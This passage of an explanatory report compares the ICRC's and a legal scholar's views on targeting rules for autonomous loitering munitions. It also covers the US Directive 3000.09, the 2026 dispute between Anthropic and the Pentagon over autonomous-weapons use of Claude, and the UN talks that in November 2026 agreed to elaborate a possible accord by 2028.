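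The two views are closer on weapons that keep learning. Sari describes a second type of weapon, modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, that recognises several kinds of target from features it has learned. He thinks that if such a weapon adjusted its own target profiles after launch, it would be hard to say whether it was still applying a person's legal judgement or making a new one. The ICRC would consider a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature if it changed in ways its user could not foresee. It also says states must repeat their legal review of a weapon when learning changes how it selects targets.

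### The two views over the clinic

Both views lead to much the same result for the ammunition truck. On the ICRC's view, the commander would have to know that any truck the munition might find in the next hour was serving the enemy, which is impossible in a town where civilians drive trucks. On Sari's view, the commander could leave part of the verification until later, but someone or something would then have to establish what the truck was carrying, and the munition's camera can't. If an officer could do so in the time available, the duty to do everything feasible would require involving the officer.

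Now suppose the munition is restricted to attacking tanks, and half an hour after launch the enemy parks one beside the clinic. The tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but the strike could cause excessive harm to patients. The ICRC would expect the commander to have foreseen that a tank might stop near a clinic. Since the commander could not be sure before launch that every possible strike in the town would be proportionate, the munition should not have been used there.

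Sari holds that the proportionality rule applies only once the munition has found this particular tank, because until then there is no target whose value anyone could weigh against the danger to the clinic. He sees three ways to meet the duty after launch:

- The munition could send its pictures to a person, who would make the assessment. This needs a working link and slows down the attack.
- Its software could weigh the harm against the advantage. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems are not sophisticated enough.
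- It could break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians or civilian objects. This asks less of the software, but Sari accepts that the weapon would lose much of its usefulness.

Almost every tank in a town is near somebody's home, so a munition that always broke off when civilians were at risk would seldom attack. It would also have to detect the risk, which it could not do if the clinic was in an unmarked cellar. For now, then, an autonomous weapon has little use near the clinic under either view unless a person checks again before it strikes.

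The disagreement will matter more if machines get better at recognising targets. Sari would let a machine carry out all four elements of verification if it could do so reliably enough and the military benefit outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would still insist that people judge in advance, however accurate the machine became. Sari's reading could save civilians if machines eventually verified targets better than hurried officers do. But it would leave armies to decide when their own machines were good enough, based on test results that outsiders seldom see.

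They also differ over speed. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an ordinary drone would let an officer watch the truck for ten more minutes, or give the clinic time to move its patients, the commander may have to use the drone. Sari agrees that people should verify a target when they can do it better and all else is equal, but he would allow a machine to do it when waiting for a person would mean losing most of the military advantage. That exception would be easier to defend while the mortar was shelling ambulances than after it had stopped firing.

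### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on these weapons. The January 2023 edition, which Sari still cited in 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each strike. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

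The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by attacking incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

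For the truck-hunting munition, the directive would require the commander to set an area and a time period, and the weapon to stay within them. It does not require the period to be ten minutes instead of two hours, the target to be a tank, or the area to be free of civilians. The directive does not prohibit a weapon designed to attack people, but such a weapon would need senior review because the exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on objects.

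American forces must still obey the law of war, including the presumption that the men at the workshop are civilians. Under the directive, a cautious commander could impose limits as strict as the ICRC's, but a less cautious one could let the weapon operate over a much larger area and still consider the level of judgement "appropriate". The limits therefore depend heavily on the reviewers and the commander.

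### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

A company that supplies software can set limits too. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a public statement in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

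The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step usually associated with companies tied to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

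The dispute was largely over who may set the limits. The directive allows autonomous weapons after review, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled them out. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's exception, it could not have used the company's models in such weapons, and Claude could not have chosen and struck the truck by itself.

The exception would have been less help to the officer with one minute per request, because Claude could still have recommended the truck for attack. It also would not have covered another company's small recognition program on a loitering munition, because a supplier's terms apply only to its own product. A customer who dislikes the terms can switch to another supplier, but the terms can still matter while few companies make models of that quality.

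### What the UN expert group agreed

In September 2026, the UN expert group adopted elements as a basis for a future instrument, but left open whether that instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements characterise the weapons, affirm that international humanitarian law applies, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and likely effects.

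His summary mentions no general ban on attacking people and no fixed limit on area or time. Applied to the town, the elements would require human judgement and control but leave room for argument about how much. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before the adoption that Türkiye does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. The delegate added that Türkiye understands one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A commander who had drawn a box around the workshop could cite that reading.

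An earlier draft, from June, was similarly ambiguous. It required states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari notes could mean either that a person must make every legal assessment or that a person must be answerable for it. The first reading would require an officer to consider the tank beside the clinic, while under the second it might be enough for the officer to answer for the software's choice. Delegations kept changing the text until September. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

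### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty with firmer limits. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people, whose status can change within seconds. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, with limits on duration, area and number of strikes.

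In the town, such a treaty would rule out a munition that sought out armed men or civilian trucks carrying ammunition. It would also rule out one that sought out only tanks, if civilians or homes were in the area. It would not cover software that recommends the truck to an officer as a target, which the ICRC treats separately. An army that accepted the treaty would have to assign a person to judge each strike near the clinic or use another method against the mortar.

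These limits would most disadvantage an army that had lost its radio links to jamming and could not otherwise reach the mortar. The ICRC answers that its limits largely match what most armies already do, and that states can agree on them more easily before other uses become common. That argument weakens as more armies use loitering munitions against a wider range of targets.

### The November 2026 decision

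The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed starting negotiations.

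The conference works by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members could block its decisions. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye had also said that the expert group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

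The talks ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that a group of experts will develop the instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

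Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states had supported such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before.

Unlike another round of open discussion, the new mandate requires the experts to deliver a product by a set date. But it does not commit any state to accept the ICRC's limits, and the consensus requirement gives Russia and the United States the same power to block them in 2028. Until then, a commander who wants to send a munition over the town must follow existing law and any policy their own state has adopted. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it.
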